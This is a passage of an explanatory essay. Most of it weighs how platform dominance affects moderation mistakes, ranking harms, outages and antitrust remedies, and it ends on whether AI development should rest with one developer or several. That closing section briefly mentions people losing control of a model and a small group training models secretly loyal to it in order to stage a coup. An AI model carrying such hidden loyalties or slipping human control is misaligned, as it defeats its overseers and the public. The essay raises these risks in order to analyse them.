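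Many smaller networks might also have hired too few Burmese-speaking reviewers, since a review team costs about the same however many users it serves. If a team costs $2 million a year, a network with 20 million users pays 10 cents per user, while each of ten networks with 2 million users pays $1 per user. A network run from Yangon would have understood the posts, but Myanmar's army could also have put more pressure on it. Facebook's dominance still did harm, because people who disliked what they saw had no other network to move to, so the company had little fear of losing them. Its dominance also made the eventual correction more effective, since one company's ban cut the army off from its main audience.

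In January 2025, Meta ended its fact-checking program in the United States and let users write corrections instead. It also allowed harsher language about subjects such as immigration and gender, and focused its automated systems mainly on the most serious violations, such as terrorism and child sexual exploitation. Zuckerberg made these changes for the more than three billion people who used Meta's apps every day. He acknowledged that Meta would catch less bad material but wrongly remove fewer posts, which is the trade-off between two kinds of mistake that Sah and Stiglitz described.

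Meta's own figures show small changes in the directions he predicted. Wrongful removals in the United States fell by about half between the last quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. Over the same period, bullying and harassment on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% of all views to 0.07–0.08%, and violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%. If people view 100 billion posts a day, every extra 0.01% means 10 million more daily views of such content. These figures don't capture the full effect on hateful posts, because Meta now permits some posts that it used to count as violations. The replacement for fact-checking started slowly. By September 2025, users had written about 15,000 corrections, and Meta had published 6% of them.

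People still disagree about whether Meta's policy change fixed an old mistake or made a new one. Meta's Oversight Board complained that the company had announced the change hastily, without showing that it had studied the risks to human rights. The change may not have been an honest judgment. Zuckerberg announced it two weeks before Trump's second inauguration, and when a reporter asked whether Trump's threats against him had influenced it, Trump replied, "Probably." Guggenberger had warned in 2023 that people should not rely on a monopolist's good moderation because the company can change its policy at any time.

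More platforms would not necessarily have meant more variety in moderation. Elon Musk had already cut moderation at X and relied on users' corrections, a system Meta said it was copying. The New York Times later reported that in December 2024 YouTube told its reviewers to leave up more rule-breaking videos if they thought the public interest justified it. Separate companies have also made the same mistake of restricting too much. In October 2020, after the FBI had warned both companies about foreign hacking, Twitter blocked links to a New York Post story about Hunter Biden's laptop and Facebook limited its spread. Twitter reversed its decision within days, and Zuckerberg conceded in 2024 that Facebook should not have limited the story.

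### Changing what people see

In January 2018 Facebook changed how it ranked posts. Zuckerberg said he wanted people to see more from friends and family, even if they spent less time on the site. The new formula scored each post by the responses it would probably get. A like was worth one point, an emoji reaction or a plain reshare five, and a substantial comment 30, according to internal documents that former employee Frances Haugen gave to the Wall Street Journal in 2021. The documents showed that Facebook also made the change because it was worried that people were posting and commenting less.

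Angry posts did well under this formula. Facebook's researchers found that misinformation and hostile posts were unusually common among reshared material. Political parties in Europe complained to Facebook that they now had to attack opponents to reach voters, and one Polish party estimated that its posts had gone from 50% to 80% negative. Parties have reasons to blame Facebook for their own tactics, but a dominant company can do this kind of harm. Newspapers and parties that disliked the formula could not ignore it, because their audience was on Facebook.

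Facebook had a partial fix long before it applied it widely. Staff proposed dropping the extra weight for posts that were likely to spread through long chains of reshares, and the company did so for political and health posts. Zuckerberg resisted extending the change if it would noticeably reduce interaction. The company also lowered the value of an angry reaction in steps, from five likes to zero. It reached zero in September 2020, two years and eight months after the new formula began. Users then saw less misinformation and less disturbing material, and they used Facebook just as much.

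A large platform can test a change on a random sample of its users more precisely than a small one can. Facebook ran many such tests, but Guggenberger objects that they only compare versions within the company's existing business model. The 2018 formula illustrates his point, because tests on samples of users could show whether people commented more, but not how political parties and publishers across Europe would behave once the whole network had changed.

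A platform can also make a harmful change without anyone deciding to. A fault caused Facebook's ranking system to boost posts it should have suppressed, including posts from people who repeatedly spread misinformation. Guggenberger cites a report in The Verge that the fault lasted six months and raised views of the affected posts by as much as 30% worldwide.

Competition would probably not have prevented the 2018 mistake, because any company that sells advertising has a reason to reward posts that get responses. Smitha Milli and colleagues (2025) studied Twitter, a much smaller company, and found that its ranking showed people more angry posts, and more hostility toward the other political side, than a chronological feed did. Users said they did not prefer the political posts it chose for them. Guggenberger concedes that competing platforms may well produce the same kind of content. Dominance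 meant that the mistake reached more people and took longer to correct.

### Did the feed change anyone's mind?

Mistakes about ranking would matter less if ranking had little effect on people's beliefs. In the largest test of that effect, around the 2020 US election, academics including Andrew Guess, Brendan Nyhan and Hunt Allcott worked with Meta's researchers on experiments that changed what volunteers saw on Facebook and Instagram. Meta paid for the research, and the academics had the final say over what they published.

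| What the researchers changed | People who took part | Effect on what they saw or did | Effect on political polarization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showed posts in order of time, for three months | About 23,000 on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram | Much less time on the apps, more political and untrustworthy content, less uncivil content on Facebook | None detected |
| Removed reshared posts, for three months | About 23,000 on Facebook | Less political news, including from untrustworthy sources, and less knowledge of the news | None detected |
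| Cut posts from like-minded sources by about a third, for three months | About 23,000 on Facebook | More posts from other sources, less uncivil language | None detected |
| Paid people to leave the app for six weeks | About 20,000 on Facebook and 16,000 on Instagram | Less political activity online | Little or none |

These results are strong evidence against the belief that a ranking formula quickly makes people hate their opponents. The samples were large, and the researchers assigned people at random and committed to their main tests in advance. The time-ordered feed that many critics of Facebook recommend also showed people more untrustworthy content.

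The experiments are weaker evidence about the 2018 decision because they changed the feeds of a few thousand people while everyone else, including politicians and publishers, went on using Facebook as before. If the formula did harm by changing what parties chose to post, volunteers with a different feed would still have seen some of those posts. Three months may also be too short to undo several years of exposure.

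During the study, Facebook also made 63 emergency changes to its feed around the election, as Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues (2024) pointed out. They calculated that the share of misinformation users saw fell by at least 24%. Volunteers with altered feeds were therefore compared with people whose feeds contained less misinformation than usual, which makes the normal formula look more harmless than it may be.

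Other experiments have found effects. Allcott and colleagues (2020) paid people to leave Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections, ten months after the ranking change began. Participants' political views became less polarized, by 0.16 standard deviations, but they also knew less about the news. In 2024 Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 people. After ten days of less exposure to hostile political content, users felt about two points warmer toward the other party on a 100-point scale. Feeds seem to have modest effects on attitudes, which add up to something larger only if they last and apply to nearly everyone.

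### What size pays for

In *Dismantle or Democratize Big Tech?*, the legal scholar Paul Gowder argues that breaking up large platforms could make moderation worse. Big companies have experienced staff, many examples for training their software, and enough money to work in many languages. In 2021 Facebook said it had 40,000 people working on safety and security and had spent more than $13 billion on that work since 2016. Big companies also need advertisers, who don't want their brands next to extremist videos. Pepsi, Starbucks and other companies stopped advertising on YouTube in 2017 for that reason, and others did so in 2019.

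Small services for niche audiences often lack both the staff and the incentive to moderate harmful content. Amazon hosted the social network Parler and pressed it to deal with violent threats before the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. Gowder writes that Parler took no action. Parler's security was also poor, and days after the attack outsiders copied nearly all of its public posts, some of which included the locations where users had recorded their videos.

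Well-intentioned operators can still lack the capacity to moderate their platforms. Mastodon is a network of thousands of independent servers, many run by volunteers. In 2023 David Thiel and Renée DiResta at Stanford searched 325,000 posts from its largest servers over two days and found 112 matches for known images of child sexual abuse. Large platforms routinely scan for such images, but few volunteers have the tools or legal advice to do so.

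Dividing a platform can therefore make mistakes more frequent, and it then helps the average user only if services also correct them faster. Suppose small services make a mistake twice as often as a dominant one but fix it in a third of the time because their users would otherwise leave. The average user then suffers two thirds as much harm as with the dominant service. If small services make the mistake three times as often and take just as long to fix it, the average user suffers three times as much harm, and the only gain is that everyone is less likely to suffer at once.

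Guggenberger replies to Gowder that a monopolist's interests don't match the public's, and that control can change hands. Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and dismissed most of its employees, including many moderators. A large company's accumulated staff and experience protect its users only while its owner wants to keep them.

### Technical failures

Moderation and ranking mistakes usually took years to correct, partly because people disagreed about whether they were mistakes. Companies correct technical mistakes much faster, even when the damage is enormous, because everyone agrees that a blank screen is a failure.

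On October 4, 2021, Facebook engineers doing routine maintenance ran a command to check the capacity of the network that links the company's data centers. As Facebook (2021) explained the next day, the command cut every connection between them. A bug kept the program that checks such commands from stopping it. The servers that tell the rest of the internet where to find Facebook were still running, but their software makes them unreachable whenever they lose contact with the data centers. Engineers could not log in remotely, and the failure had broken many of the tools they would have used to find the cause. When they went to the data centers in person, strict security slowed them down.

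Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp stayed down for about six or seven hours. The blog post *The Router Change That Deleted Facebook* (2026) cites a Reuters figure of 3.5 billion users. Other networks slowed because billions of devices kept sending requests for Facebook's address. The head of an internet research group told Krebs on Security (2021) that such stray requests had risen by 40% worldwide. Telegram, a rival messaging app, said it gained 70 million users that day. Many people could therefore find a substitute, at least for messaging friends who also moved.

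Smaller companies have failures of this kind too, and probably more of them. But the three apps would not have failed at the same moment with separate owners and equipment, which they had before Facebook bought Instagram and WhatsApp. If each of three independent apps failed at random for six hours a year, all three would be down together for about a hundredth of a second a year. This harm came from concentration, though not necessarily from dominance, since a company with three small apps on one network would also lose all three.

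On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to customers' Windows computers. The update contained a rule that checked for a specific 21st value, but CrowdStrike's software supplied only 20, so it read past the end of its list and crashed the computer. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that tests missed the mismatch because earlier rules had accepted any value in the 21st place. Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* reported that the update was live for 78 minutes.

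Microsoft estimated in *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) that CrowdStrike's update affected 8.5 million computers, fewer than 1% of all Windows machines. The affected computers mattered because large organizations used them for critical work. For *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (2025), Tully, Rao and colleagues scanned the internet connections of 2,232 American hospitals and detected disruptions at 759. Of the 1,098 services that failed, 239 had a direct role in patient care, including systems for viewing scans and monitoring fetuses. Most hospital services came back within six hours, but about 8% took more than two days because somebody had to repair each computer by hand. Tully and colleagues did not measure whether any patients were harmed.

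Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) estimated that the CrowdStrike outage directly cost Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion, and that insurance would cover at most 10% to 20% of the loss. Health care lost the most, at $1.94 billion, according to the Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption*. Parametrix sells insurance against such outages, so it has a reason to emphasize the cost.

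CrowdStrike was not dominant. A reinsurance broker quoted by S&P Global estimated its market share at about 20%, though half of the Fortune 500 used it. Its customers could have chosen a rival, but rivals have made the same mistake. In 2010, for example, a faulty McAfee update disabled Windows computers around the world. The 2024 failure was so large because CrowdStrike sent the update to everyone at once. It now releases such updates to successively larger groups, and customers can choose when to install them. Either precaution would have limited the harm without any change in the company's size.

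Amazon's cloud service, which rents computing power to other companies, failed on the night of October 19, 2025. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the failure to a program that updates the internet addresses of one of its databases. Amazon ran three independent copies of the program as a safeguard, but interference between two of them helped cause the failure. One copy fell behind and replaced the newest list of addresses with an old one. A second copy, which was clearing out old lists, then deleted that list, leaving the database with no address.

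Engineers restored the addresses in less than three hours, but the systems that depended on the database came back overloaded, and the disruption lasted about fourteen and a half hours. It affected services including Slack and Snapchat, according to ThousandEyes' *AWS Outage Analysis* (2025). Amazon divides its cloud into regions to contain such failures, and this one began in northern Virginia. Customers who kept copies of their data in other regions could still use them. But the regions were not fully separate. For about an hour and a half, some customers in every region could not log in to a different database because its software relied on a login service in Virginia.

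Amazon has roughly 30% of the cloud market, so this outage too was mainly the failure of a shared supplier. Its customers can switch to Microsoft or Google, but switching protects them only against Amazon's mistakes. Nine days later, a faulty configuration change at Microsoft took down parts of its own cloud for several hours. Because the two outages did not overlap, a company that could run on either cloud would have avoided both. Few companies pay every month for a second copy of their systems, since outages of this size are rare.

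Outages that happen close together may have different causes. Between November 11 and 17, 2026, problems hit Microsoft's email and office services, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, Marriott and the US National Security Agency, and a fault at the Federal Aviation Administration stopped departures nationwide for more than four hours. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the government and the companies said there was no evidence that a cyberattack or any common cause linked them. Microsoft blamed a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun installing in the summer, and JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug.

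The National Security Agency's outage occurred when some of its systems failed to restart after staff repaired security flaws in PHP, a programming language used by websites around the world, according to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. AI had helped to find the flaws, and the rush to fix them caused limited outages elsewhere. No dominant company controls PHP, which is free to use and has many contributors, but many organizations depend on it, so they all had to make risky repairs at about the same time.

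## Ways to divide power over platforms

With separate owners, Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp might not have gone down together in 2021, but Facebook's ranking would probably still have rewarded angry posts. A comparison of ways to divide a platform's power should therefore cover which decisions each one gives to someone else and what users lose as a result.

### Break-ups

A break-up moves part of a company to a new owner. It works fastest when the parts already run as separate services. If Meta sold Instagram, Facebook and Instagram would have separate management the next day, and no user would have to switch apps. Splitting Facebook itself into two equal networks probably wouldn't work for long, because users would move to whichever network became slightly larger.

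Selling Google's Chrome browser would have had a more indirect effect. Many Americans search through Chrome, and the buyer could have sent those searches to a rival, but it would not have decided how Google ranks web pages.

Judge Mehta declined to order that sale in September 2025. A year later Judge Brinkema declined to break up Google's advertising software business. The table shows what each ordered instead. It draws on the Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026) and Montoya's *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* (2026).

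| | Search | Advertising software |
|---|---|---|
| Sale refused | The Chrome browser | The ad exchange and the publishers' ad server |
| What Google must share | A one-time snapshot of data from its web index, data on users' behavior, and, for five years, search results and text ads | Real-time bids and data, with rival ad servers and with Prebid, an open-source auction system |
| What Google must stop | Exclusive contracts for default placement | Favoring its own exchange when it bids for advertisers |
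| Other requests refused | A ban on paying for default placement | A fifteen-year term (the order lasts six) and most protections against retaliation |

Mehta reasoned that the more drastic a remedy is, the stronger the link must be between the illegal conduct and the monopoly. Google's contracts had contributed significantly to its dominance but were not the only cause, so he did not order a sale. He also let Google keep paying for default placement, which brought Apple $20 billion in 2022. He agreed that these payments give phone and browser makers a reason to stay with Google, but he feared that a ban would hurt those companies and, through them, consumers. He couldn't say how likely that was, and he offered to reconsider if competition doesn't recover.

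Brinkema called a sale of the exchange "neither realistic nor needed," according to TechSpot's *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law*. The government had no committed buyer, and she thought AI might transform the industry before the breakup was finished. Montoya objects that buyers could not commit before examining what they were buying, and that Google had a record of replacing each coercive policy with a new one. Vaheesan (2026), in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, objects that both judges found Google had broken the law but left it able to do so again. He works for the Open Markets Institute, which filed briefs supporting the government in both cases.

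Judges make mistakes too, and a forced sale is much harder to reverse than an order to share data. That is a fair reason to try data sharing first, provided somebody checks the results and acts on them. Tech Policy Press published the view that the search remedies can work even if Google remains dominant, and that the court could strengthen them by requiring more frequent data disclosures and better terms for rivals.

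However, a second search engine protects people from Google's ranking mistakes only if it ranks pages differently, and a rival that displays Google's results copies the mistakes along with the quality. Mehta limited this copying by capping the share of a rival's queries that Google may answer at 40% in the first year and lowering the cap after that. Google's index and user data should help rivals build their own engines, but an engine that learns from the clicks of Google's users may rank pages much as Google does.

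The process is also slow. The government sued Google over search in October 2020. MLex's *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Mehta refused to pause the sharing orders during the appeal, partly because the sharing was still months away. Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* reports that Google later told the court that the enforcers' detailed proposals went beyond the court's order.

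On appeal, Google argues that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws" (MediaPost, *Google Pushes Court To Reverse Search Monopoly Verdict*, 2026). The states want the payment ban that Mehta refused, arguing that Google can otherwise use the proceeds of its past conduct to buy future defaults (Law360, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). The Department of Justice did not appeal Mehta's refusal to order the sale of Chrome, so Google would keep the browser even if the government won completely.

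The Amazon and Apple trials will test whether other kinds of conduct are illegal. The FTC accuses Amazon of punishing sellers who offer lower prices elsewhere and of pushing them to use its warehouses. The Justice Department accuses Apple of limiting how well rival apps, watches and digital wallets work with the iPhone. If the government wins the Apple case, an order requiring Apple to let those products connect to the iPhone would fit the complaint better than a break-up.

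Antitrust law punishes misconduct, but users are just as exposed to a platform's mistakes if it became dominant through luck or a better product. A reformer who wants to divide power to limit the harm from mistakes therefore needs a rule based on size rather than conduct.

### Interoperability and data portability

Interoperability lets people on one service reach people or functions on another, as customers of different phone companies can call each other. In the tipping model, suppose that contacts on the other service are worth a fraction *k* of what they would be worth on the user's own. The strength of the network effect then falls from *n* to *n*(1 − *k*), and the market stays divided if

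*n*(1 − *k*) < *t*.

With *n* = 30 and *t* = 20, *k* has to be more than a third. Interoperability also makes it easier to leave a platform. Without it, a user with 90 contacts on one platform and 10 on the other would tolerate an 80-point drop in quality before moving alone. Interoperability reduces that to 80(1 − *k*) points, which is 40 if *k* is a half but 72 if *k* is a tenth.

The European Union's Digital Markets Act sets duties for "gatekeepers," very large companies whose services connect businesses with users. A service normally qualifies if it has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and the European Commission doesn't have to prove that the company did anything wrong. By May 2024 the Commission had named Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Booking, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft as gatekeepers. Most of their duties began in March 2024, and the Commission can fine them up to 10% of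 their worldwide revenue for breaking the rules.

Under the Act, WhatsApp and Messenger must let a rival messaging service connect if it asks. The duty first covered messages between two people, and extends to groups after two years and to voice and video calls after four. Uptake has been tiny. In November 2025 Meta announced WhatsApp's first two connections, to the little-known apps BirdyChat and Haiket. WhatsApp users have to switch the feature on, and if few do, *k* stays close to zero.

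Signal and Threema, better-known rivals that promote their privacy, turned the offer down, saying that connecting to WhatsApp would weaken their protections. The Act requires connected services to preserve encryption, which hides what people write but not who writes to whom. Since connecting is voluntary for the smaller service, nobody has to accept less privacy. But the duty then gives the least help to the rivals whose choices differ most from WhatsApp's, and these rivals would best protect users against a mistake by Meta.

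Apple had to allow other app stores on iPhones in the EU, but it set conditions that developers disliked, including a charge of €0.50 per install per year above the first million. In April 2025 the Commission fined it €500 million for restricting what developers could tell customers about cheaper offers elsewhere, and Apple appealed. Epic Games hoped its mobile store would reach 100 million installs across Android and iPhones worldwide by the end of 2024, but it got about 29 million. MacPaw, a Ukrainian software company, decided to close its iPhone store in February 2026 and blamed Apple's changing terms.

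Still, a rival with few customers can have an effect. Apple had long banned emulators, programs that play old console games, from its store. It lifted the ban worldwide in April 2024, less than two weeks before AltStore, a small independent store, opened in the EU with an emulator as its main attraction. The timing suggests that a small competitor pushed Apple to reconsider a rule many users thought was a mistake, though Apple may have had other reasons.

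The same point about switching follows from the formula for harm in a market, *sh*/*c*. If the share of customers who leave a faulty service each year rises from 5% to 10%, total harm falls by half, even though nine out of ten still stay. This is the best answer to the objection that most users won't move. That answer fails if the new options attract almost nobody, and choice screens have had mixed results. After Apple began asking European iPhone users to pick a browser, the small company Aloha said its EU users had risen by 250% in a month, but from a very low base.

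Apple objects mainly on security grounds, arguing that outside stores expose people to fraud and malware. It has also withheld some features from Europe, such as controlling an iPhone from a Mac, because it would have to open them to other companies' devices. The security risk is real, but Apple still checks apps from other stores for malware, and Macs have always run software from any source. A clearer drawback is that Apple can no longer keep out apps it objects to. In 2025, AltStore carried a pornography app, and Apple complained publicly.

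Data portability, the right to take one's data to another service, helps less on its own. Phone customers who switch carriers can keep their numbers and still call everyone they know. A Facebook user who downloads her photographs can't move her friends to the new service, and they may not want her to give their details to a company they have never dealt with.

### Middleware and open protocols

Middleware is independent software that a user chooses to rank or filter a platform's content. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama and colleagues at Stanford proposed it in 2020 as a way to take editorial power away from platforms without splitting their networks. A Facebook user would keep all her contacts but could let a newspaper, a church or a small company rank her feed. The browser extension that reordered people's X feeds in 2024 worked this way and showed that outsiders can test a ranking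 formula without the platform's help.

Platforms can resist such tools. In 2021 Facebook threatened legal action against Louis Barclay, who had written an extension that let people unfollow everyone at once. The researcher Ethan Zuckerman asked a court to declare a similar tool legal before he released it, but a judge dismissed the suit in 2024 because Zuckerman had not yet built the tool. Platforms also have a good reason for caution. A service that ranks a user's feed has to read posts by the user's friends, so dividing power over ranking among a hundred middleware services would create a hundred places from which private data could leak.

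In *Platform Federalism*, the legal scholar Monteiro (2026) doubts that middleware would divide power for long. Many users would keep the platform's default, and the rest might settle on one popular provider, as web users did with Google. Providers funded by advertising would also share Facebook's incentives.

Suppose 80% of users keep the platform's default ranking and the others divide evenly among ten independent services. Using the standard deviation for unequal shares, volatility falls by only about 20%, compared with 70% if ten services had equal shares.

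Open protocols go further and let anyone run the service itself, as Mastodon's server administrators do. Bluesky separates the storage of accounts, the ranking of posts and the labeling of harmful content, so that different people can provide each one. In principle, Bluesky users can move their accounts to another host and keep their posts and followers.

Mastodon and Bluesky both grew when people were angry at X, but they are still much smaller than the dominant platforms. Mastodon had about 2.5 million monthly users at its peak in late 2022 and fewer than a million by 2025. Bluesky reached 41.2 million registered accounts by the end of 2025, but far fewer people use it daily. Meta's Threads had 400 million monthly users by August 2025.

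Users also crowd together on open networks. Jiahui He and colleagues (2023) followed about 136,000 people who moved from Twitter to Mastodon and found that about 96% of them joined the largest quarter of its servers. Most also kept their Twitter accounts. Nearly everyone on Bluesky uses the company's hosts and app. When those hosts had network problems in April 2025, the service went down for most people, as a centralized one would have.

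The open design nevertheless gave users a way around one company's decision. In August 2025 Bluesky blocked its app in Mississippi because it could not afford to comply with the state's age-verification law. Independent apps on the same network kept working there, so people could still reach the same accounts and posts.

Moderation is the hardest power to divide. Bluesky's users filed 9.97 million reports in 2025, up from 6.48 million in 2024. Users can add outside labeling services to suit their tastes, but the company still handles the most serious cases for almost everyone. On Mastodon, each server handles its own moderation, so one person sometimes has to do all of it. In 2023 the administrator of mastodon.lol, worn down by users' quarrels, announced that he would close it, and about 12,000 people had to find another server.

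Administrators of Mastodon servers also cannot remove a harmful server from the network. When Gab, a network popular with the far right, adopted Mastodon's software in 2019, other administrators could only cut their connections to it. Monteiro compares this arrangement to a confederation, a league of states without a central government strong enough to enforce the common agreement. Disconnecting may be enough for opinions that some people find offensive, since each server protects its own members, but it doesn't stop material that harms people outside the server, such as images of child abuse.

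### Power for users as a group

Monteiro's own proposal is to keep the platform whole and divide the authority to govern it. Communities of users, such as Facebook groups or the forums on Reddit, would control what members may post, how posts are ranked and even some features of the page. A professional association could require formal manners, while a forum for debate could rank people by how often they had changed someone's mind.

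The company would keep only a few powers. It would remove child sexual abuse material, answer copyright claims and fight organized manipulation, which communities usually can't detect. It could also step in when a community failed to enforce shared rules, first with warnings, then with temporary supervision or a ban. An agreed body would settle disputes over who had overstepped. Grouping disputes by community would make this more practical, since 1.8 billion people used Facebook groups in 2020 but there were only tens of millions of groups.

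A "compact" between the users and the company would set these limits. Assemblies of users would work out their demands, and the company would then bargain with them much as an employer bargains with a union. Congress would encourage companies to agree by making part of their legal protection under Section 230 depend on it. This 1996 law largely shields American platforms from liability for what users post. Monteiro argues that Congress passed it expecting users to gain control over what they saw, but that the power went to the platforms instead.

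Reddit's volunteer moderators run their own forums, but only as long as the company lets them. In 2023 thousands of forums closed to protest new fees that threatened outside apps, and Reddit took over some of the forums. Under a compact, the moderators could have challenged the takeover before an independent body.

Communities could also vote to leave a platform together and take their shared archive with them. Members who disliked the destination could opt out. No single user can get enough of her contacts to switch at once, so a collective move makes the threat of exit believable without breaking up the platform. This is the plan's most original contribution to the argument about leaders' mistakes. But it depends on how much of a person's network belongs to one community, and most people's contacts are spread over many.

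Communities can also misuse their power. Monteiro notes reports of moderators who took bribes to promote posts, and a small group's leaders can be as arbitrary as a large company. Madison had the same worry about small republics. The plan fits Reddit, Discord and Facebook groups much better than TikTok or YouTube, where most people watch strangers' videos and belong to no community. Monteiro suggests creators on those services could bargain, but admits ordinary viewers would gain little. Nobody has tried the full arrangement, and he doubts companies would adopt it without pressure.

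### Regulating a platform that stays whole

Pasquale's Hamiltonians would supervise a dominant platform as if it were a water or electricity utility. A regulator could require it to serve everyone on fair terms, explain its decisions and hear appeals. This would keep the benefits of a single shared network. It would also give citizens a form of voice, because they could press the government to press the company, but users would still have nowhere else to go.

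The regulator can also be wrong, and its mistakes affect every company it supervises. From 1938 to 1978 the US Civil Aeronautics Board set airline fares and admitted no new major airline. People could see how much this raised fares only because the Board had no authority over flights within a single state. In 1965 the legal scholar Michael Levine showed that fares inside California were about half those on routes of similar length elsewhere, and comparisons like his helped persuade Congress to abolish the controls.

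Rules for the technology industry have gone wrong in similar ways. Rebecca Janßen and colleagues (2022) estimated that the EU's 2018 privacy law caused about a third of the apps in Google's store to disappear and halved the number of new ones. Some of those apps may have misused people's data, so losing them may have done some good. But a law meant partly to restrain large companies can strengthen them if smaller competitors can't afford to comply.

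The Digital Markets Act avoids some of this by binding only the gatekeepers. Other governments can also observe its effects, because Apple sells the same phones under different rules in Europe and the United States. If European users suffer more fraud or wait longer for useful features, those governments can learn from it. The comparison would disappear if every country copied the European rules at once.

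Supervising speech is riskier than supervising fares, because a regulator that approved Facebook's rules on political posts would give the government influence over what most citizens read, and the regulator's mistakes would affect every platform it supervised. The EU's Digital Services Act mostly does not give regulators this power. It requires large platforms to assess risks, open their data to researchers and let users appeal. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for failures that included misleading verification badges. Monteiro objects that such duties change how a platform governs but not who governs it.

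Users could also have a say inside the company. Facebook tried this in 2009, when it promised to follow a user vote if at least 30% of active users took part. In December 2012 about 669,000 people voted, 88% of them against changes that Facebook had proposed. With a billion users, 300 million would have had to vote for the result to be binding. Facebook made the changes, one of which ended user votes.

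A citizens' jury avoids the turnout problem by choosing people at random. A sample of 1,000 users would normally come within about three percentage points of what all users would say if they had heard the same evidence. Meta has run three such forums with Stanford University, on subjects including AI chatbots. The forums only advise Meta, and Meta chooses the questions, so they can't correct a mistake that the company would prefer not to discuss.

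Meta's Oversight Board has more formal power. It can overrule the company on individual posts. In May 2021 it upheld Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump but objected that an indefinite penalty had no basis in the company's rules, and Facebook then set a term of two years. But the Board decides only a few dozen cases a year in full, a tiny fraction of the number of posts Meta removes by mistake. Meta decides how far a ruling applies to similar posts, and it must answer the Board's broader recommendations but need not follow them. It has also kept ranking and design outside the Board's authority.

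The Board could become more useful if other companies accepted its rulings, and the trust that funds it has already launched a European body to settle users' disputes with platforms. Monteiro reports that some scholars worry about that kind of growth. If several platforms took their rules from the same few judges, users who left one platform over a bad rule would find the same rule on the next.

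## One AI developer or several

A platform can repeal a bad rule, but the companies building the most capable AI systems might make mistakes that nobody can undo. People could lose control of a model, or thieves could copy one that helps them make a biological weapon. It therefore matters how many companies could make such mistakes and who would notice in time.

### How concentrated the field is

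Three American developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, led the field at the end of 2026 and were close together. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

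The same three companies get most of the business. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated that in 2025 Anthropic received 40% of what businesses spent on access to language models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. By the formula for leaders with unequal shares, that spending was about as concentrated as if three or four companies had split it equally.

A newcomer needs a lot of money. Training a new version of a leading model costs billions of dollars, according to the entrepreneur Andy Konwinski in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*. Anthropic raised $81 billion, the most of any company so far, when it sold shares to the public in November 2026, according to Ortutay (2026) in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Universities cannot match such sums. Konstantin Pilz and colleagues (2025) cataloged about 500 AI supercomputers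 and found that private companies' share of their computing power rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. The United States had about 75% of the total and China about 15%.

The developers also share suppliers. In 2025 one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactured nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, including those designed by Nvidia, Google and Amazon. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together had more than 60% of the cloud market. That November OpenAI agreed to buy $38 billion of computing from Amazon, which was already one of Anthropic's main suppliers. The same month, Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft, a large shareholder in OpenAI. An outage like Amazon's in October 2025 could therefore disrupt rival developers at the same time.

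### Forethought's comparison

Some people think Western governments should go further and combine the leading developers into a single project. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, compared one project with several on racing, concentration of power and security. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do.

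Developers who are racing have less time for safety work and find it harder to pause. A single project would have no Western rival to race against, though teams inside it might still compete. Forethought doubts that this would help much, because regulation could also restrain several companies and competition sometimes rewards caution. Companies may expose flaws in one another's systems, or publish safety research to look more responsible than their rivals.

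Merging American AI projects into one could help or hurt the United States in its race with China. If the United States pooled its computing power, it might build up a longer lead, which would let it slow down at the critical moment without falling behind. But a merged project would probably be more bureaucratic and less inventive, and China might respond by pooling its own resources. Leaders who had justified the merger as a way to beat China might also find it politically hard to pause.

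Forethought is more confident that one project would concentrate power. No other Western organization would have both the expertise and the motive to expose its misconduct. The project would also work closely with the US government, so each would be less able to check the other. With no rival, it would have little reason to sell its best systems, which would leave everyone else with weaker ones. Its founders could build in safeguards, such as letting many companies adapt and resell its models. But the project could drop these safeguards once it was powerful enough to ignore them, whereas competition forces several companies to keep selling their models.

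The main security worry is the theft of a model's weights, the numbers produced by training and needed to run the model. A single project would have fewer systems to guard and more money to guard them, but it would also be a more tempting target. If thieves have a 5% chance each year of stealing the weights from any one of three separate projects, they have about a 14% chance of stealing from at least one. A single project would therefore be safer unless the extra attention nearly tripled its risk. Forethought thinks a merger would do more to keep weights from small groups than from China, which has the skill to steal them and would have more reason to try.

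Forethought concludes that a single project would probably be worse than several because it would concentrate power, but stresses that this is very uncertain. It expects how well either arrangement is run to matter more than the number of projects.

Much of this reasoning concerns abuse of power. Forethought worries most that a small group could use a single project to stage a coup, perhaps by training models that are secretly loyal to the group. Someone who worries only about honest mistakes should give Forethought's conclusion less weight, though mistakes would also be harder to catch without rivals who could expose misconduct.

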